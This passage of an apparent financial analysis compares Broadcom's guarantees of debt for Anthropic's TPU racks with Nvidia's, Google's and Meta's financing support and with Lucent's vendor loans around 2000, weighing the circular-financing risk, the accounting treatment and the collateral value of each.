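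On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress acknowledged that some people would call the company's support for AI laboratories circular financing. She replied that the laboratories had strong demand and that Nvidia could move the chips to other customers. She expected laboratories that rely on Nvidia's balance sheet to provide roughly a quarter of its business the following year. This share of Nvidia's sales is unrelated to Huang's 25%, but it is close to the 28% of projected AI chip revenue that the June and October deals could provide for Broadcom, so the two companies may depend on such support to a similar degree.

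Analysts disagreed about whether outside money resolves the concern about circular financing. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley thought it eased the concern, because other investors would supply most of the capital. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called Nvidia's support "in a certain sense, a price cut" (Roytburg, 2026, *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded*). Nvidia gives up some profit to make borrowing cheaper for its customers, but the listed price of its chips stays the same.

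Thompson's description also fits Broadcom, except that a guarantor doesn't know how large its discount is until the customer repays or defaults. Felix Wang of Hedgeye Risk Management said such support also makes future demand more sensitive to credit conditions.

Investors in Nvidia's debt were also nervous. The price of insuring that debt for five years roughly doubled in July, to a record of about 82 basis points, then eased after Huang explained that outside investors would supply the money, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia calms its own credit market*. By 8 October, the price was back up to 84 basis points.

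### Google and the Lake Mariner data centre

Google partly backs the $15.2 billion of debt on five data centres that will house Anthropic's TPUs. Epoch AI compared this support directly with Broadcom's. The data centres will have 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, so the debt comes to about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, less than a third of what the June deal raised per gigawatt of chips.

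At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf is building 378 megawatts of capacity. TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion from investors and will own the buildings. Fluidstack, which supplies AI computing capacity, will start paying rent on each building when TeraWulf delivers it. Its first lease lasts ten years, with two optional five-year extensions. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for running the equipment, and Fluidstack's rent goes towards the debt.

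If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or it can make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. Google's support for each building starts only when that building's lease starts. Until then, investors depend on TeraWulf to finish the work.

Those conditions may explain why the debt was expensive. It pays 7.75%, compared with 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom backed in June, although Moody's rated Google's parent company four steps higher than Broadcom. Epoch AI suggested that investors wanted compensation for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's support. A strong guarantor evidently lowers the interest rate much less when its guarantee starts late or covers only some of the risks. The October lenders therefore had reason to bargain over the terms of Broadcom's guarantee as well as its size.

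Google's support could also affect how much Broadcom would lose if Anthropic failed. Anthropic would probably stop paying Fluidstack, which might then default on its own rent. Google could take over the buildings and keep the TPUs running, perhaps for its own customers, which would preserve more of the racks' value. If Google made the termination payment instead, Broadcom's lenders might have to find new space for the racks while looking for a buyer.

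### Meta's guarantee to Blue Owl's vehicle

One estimate of about $70 billion in this kind of support included guarantees from Meta, Nvidia and Broadcom, though Meta is the tenant, not the seller. Meta's guarantee is a useful comparison because it is also a residual value guarantee and rating agencies have argued about it publicly.

Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl jointly own an SPV called Beignet Investor, which raised $27.3 billion of debt to build the Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Meta will lease the site from 2029. It has committed to only four years of rent, about $12.3 billion in total, though it can renew the leases for up to 20 years. The committed rent is less than half the debt, so lenders needed protection in case Meta left.

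Meta therefore guaranteed the data centre's value for the first 16 years of operation. The guaranteed amount starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. Suppose it has fallen to $25 billion when Meta decides not to renew, and the data centre is then worth $20 billion. Meta would pay the $5 billion difference, provided other conditions were met.

Meta can largely avoid such a payment by renewing the leases, whereas Broadcom has no similar control over whether Anthropic defaults. But Broadcom's promise has an advantage for lenders, because Broadcom could still pay if Anthropic alone failed. Meta's guarantee would be worth little if Meta became insolvent and stopped paying rent.

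Meta's guarantee also isn't circular, because Meta sells nothing to the SPV and records no revenue from the deal. Its critics complain that it has kept a large obligation off its balance sheet, which is a separate problem from a seller inflating demand for its products.

The two guarantees also follow different accounting rules. Broadcom generally has to record a guarantee's fair value from the start, but a tenant's guarantee within its own lease does not count as a liability until a payment becomes probable, according to the Moody's report *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). Meta recorded no liability for its guarantee at the end of 2025.

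S&P did not count Meta's guarantee as debt because an outside appraiser had valued the data centre well above the guaranteed amount. Moody's warned that it might add to its measure of a company's debt in such cases. Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounts but found it "especially challenging" to judge whether the special-purpose vehicle (SPV) belonged on Meta's balance sheet, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026).

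S&P's reasoning would be hard to apply to Broadcom. An appraiser can value a data centre by comparing it with other buildings that have land and a power connection, but has few sales of used TPUs to use for comparison. This may be why Bank of America expected S&P to be stricter with Broadcom.

### The cases side by side

The table annualizes Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. The percentages show the most a guarantor could owe as a share of the money raised or the size of the project, not the likely losses.

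| Case | Who supplies the cash | Who guarantees | Maximum cover | Collateral | Customer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent's loans, around 2000 | Lucent | Nobody, so Lucent bears the loss | None | Usually the customer's equipment | Small at many new operators |
| June deal | Banks, insurers and funds | Broadcom | 84% | TPU racks | Anthropic, about $68 billion |
| October deal | Banks and private credit funds | Broadcom | About 69% | TPU racks | Anthropic, about $68 billion |
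| Nvidia's programme | Outside investors | Nvidia, for some projects | Up to 25% of a project | Nvidia chips and related equipment | Varies |
| Nvidia's Ohio guarantee | SB Energy and its backers | Nvidia | $105 billion of rent and power payments | Data-centre site | OpenAI, over $25 billion in February 2026 |
| Lake Mariner | Investors in the project's debt | Google | Part of the loss if Fluidstack defaults | Data centre | Anthropic, about $68 billion, paying through Fluidstack |
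| Hyperion | Investors in the SPV | Meta, the tenant | About $28 billion at first, slightly more than the debt | Data centre | Meta, about $200 billion in 2025 |

Among recent cases where the share is known, only Meta covers a larger share of the debt than Broadcom, and Meta is guaranteeing its own lease. Broadcom has taken on an unusually large share of another company's risk. Its collateral also probably loses value faster than a data centre and has fewer possible buyers than Nvidia's chips.

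### How far the telecom comparison holds

Lucent's borrowers were separate companies, but they depended on the same investors for continued funding. When those investors lost confidence in new network operators, many of the loans went bad at the same time. Broadcom's risk is even more concentrated, because Anthropic is the only tenant in both the June and October deals.

Some firms also finance both Nvidia's chips and Broadcom's. Apollo and Blackstone are partners in Nvidia's programme and lent to Anthropic's SPV in June. Blackstone also leads the October deal's junior debt. Large losses on loans for Nvidia's chips could make these firms less willing to finance Broadcom's, even if Anthropic were still paying its rent on time.

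Lucent's experience also suggests that a guarantor's risk extends beyond its guarantee. Lucent's restructuring and asset charges were far larger than its provisions for bad loans. Broadcom could owe nearly $30 billion on its two guarantees in a severe slump, but a lasting fall in orders could easily cost it more, since it projects $115 billion of AI chip revenue for 2027 alone.

By one measure, Broadcom has committed more to customer financing, relative to its revenue, than Lucent did. Lucent's credit commitments equalled about a fifth of its annual sales. The maximums on Broadcom's two guarantees equal about 63% of its projected AI chip revenue for 2027, though the share would be lower if software revenue were included.

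The comparison with Lucent is weaker on cash, because Lucent lent its own money and had to wait for its customers to repay it, whereas the SPV pays Broadcom at once. Broadcom could therefore have had the cash from the sales for years before it faced a claim on its guarantee. Outside lenders also examine Anthropic before they commit, although the guarantee gives the senior lenders less reason to be strict.

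The junior lenders in the October deal give Broadcom protection that Lucent lacked. If the racks sold for half of what the SPV owed, roughly Lucent's loss rate, Broadcom would bear less than half of the loss. Lucent bore the whole loss on loans it made and kept.

Anthropic is also a much stronger customer than the new network operators, many of which borrowed before they had enough subscribers to pay for their networks. It has revenue of about $68 billion a year, which already covers most of its costs. Fast growth alone would be weaker evidence of financial strength, since some of the operators that failed had also grown quickly.

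The convertible notes resemble Lucent's loans much more than Broadcom's guarantees do, because Broadcom itself would be extending credit to Anthropic and no outside lender would bear the first loss. The notes are capped at $42 billion, about 37% of Broadcom's projected AI chip revenue for 2027, while Lucent's credit commitments were a smaller share of its sales. But this risk is still mostly hypothetical, because Anthropic has little need for the notes while it has plenty of cash.
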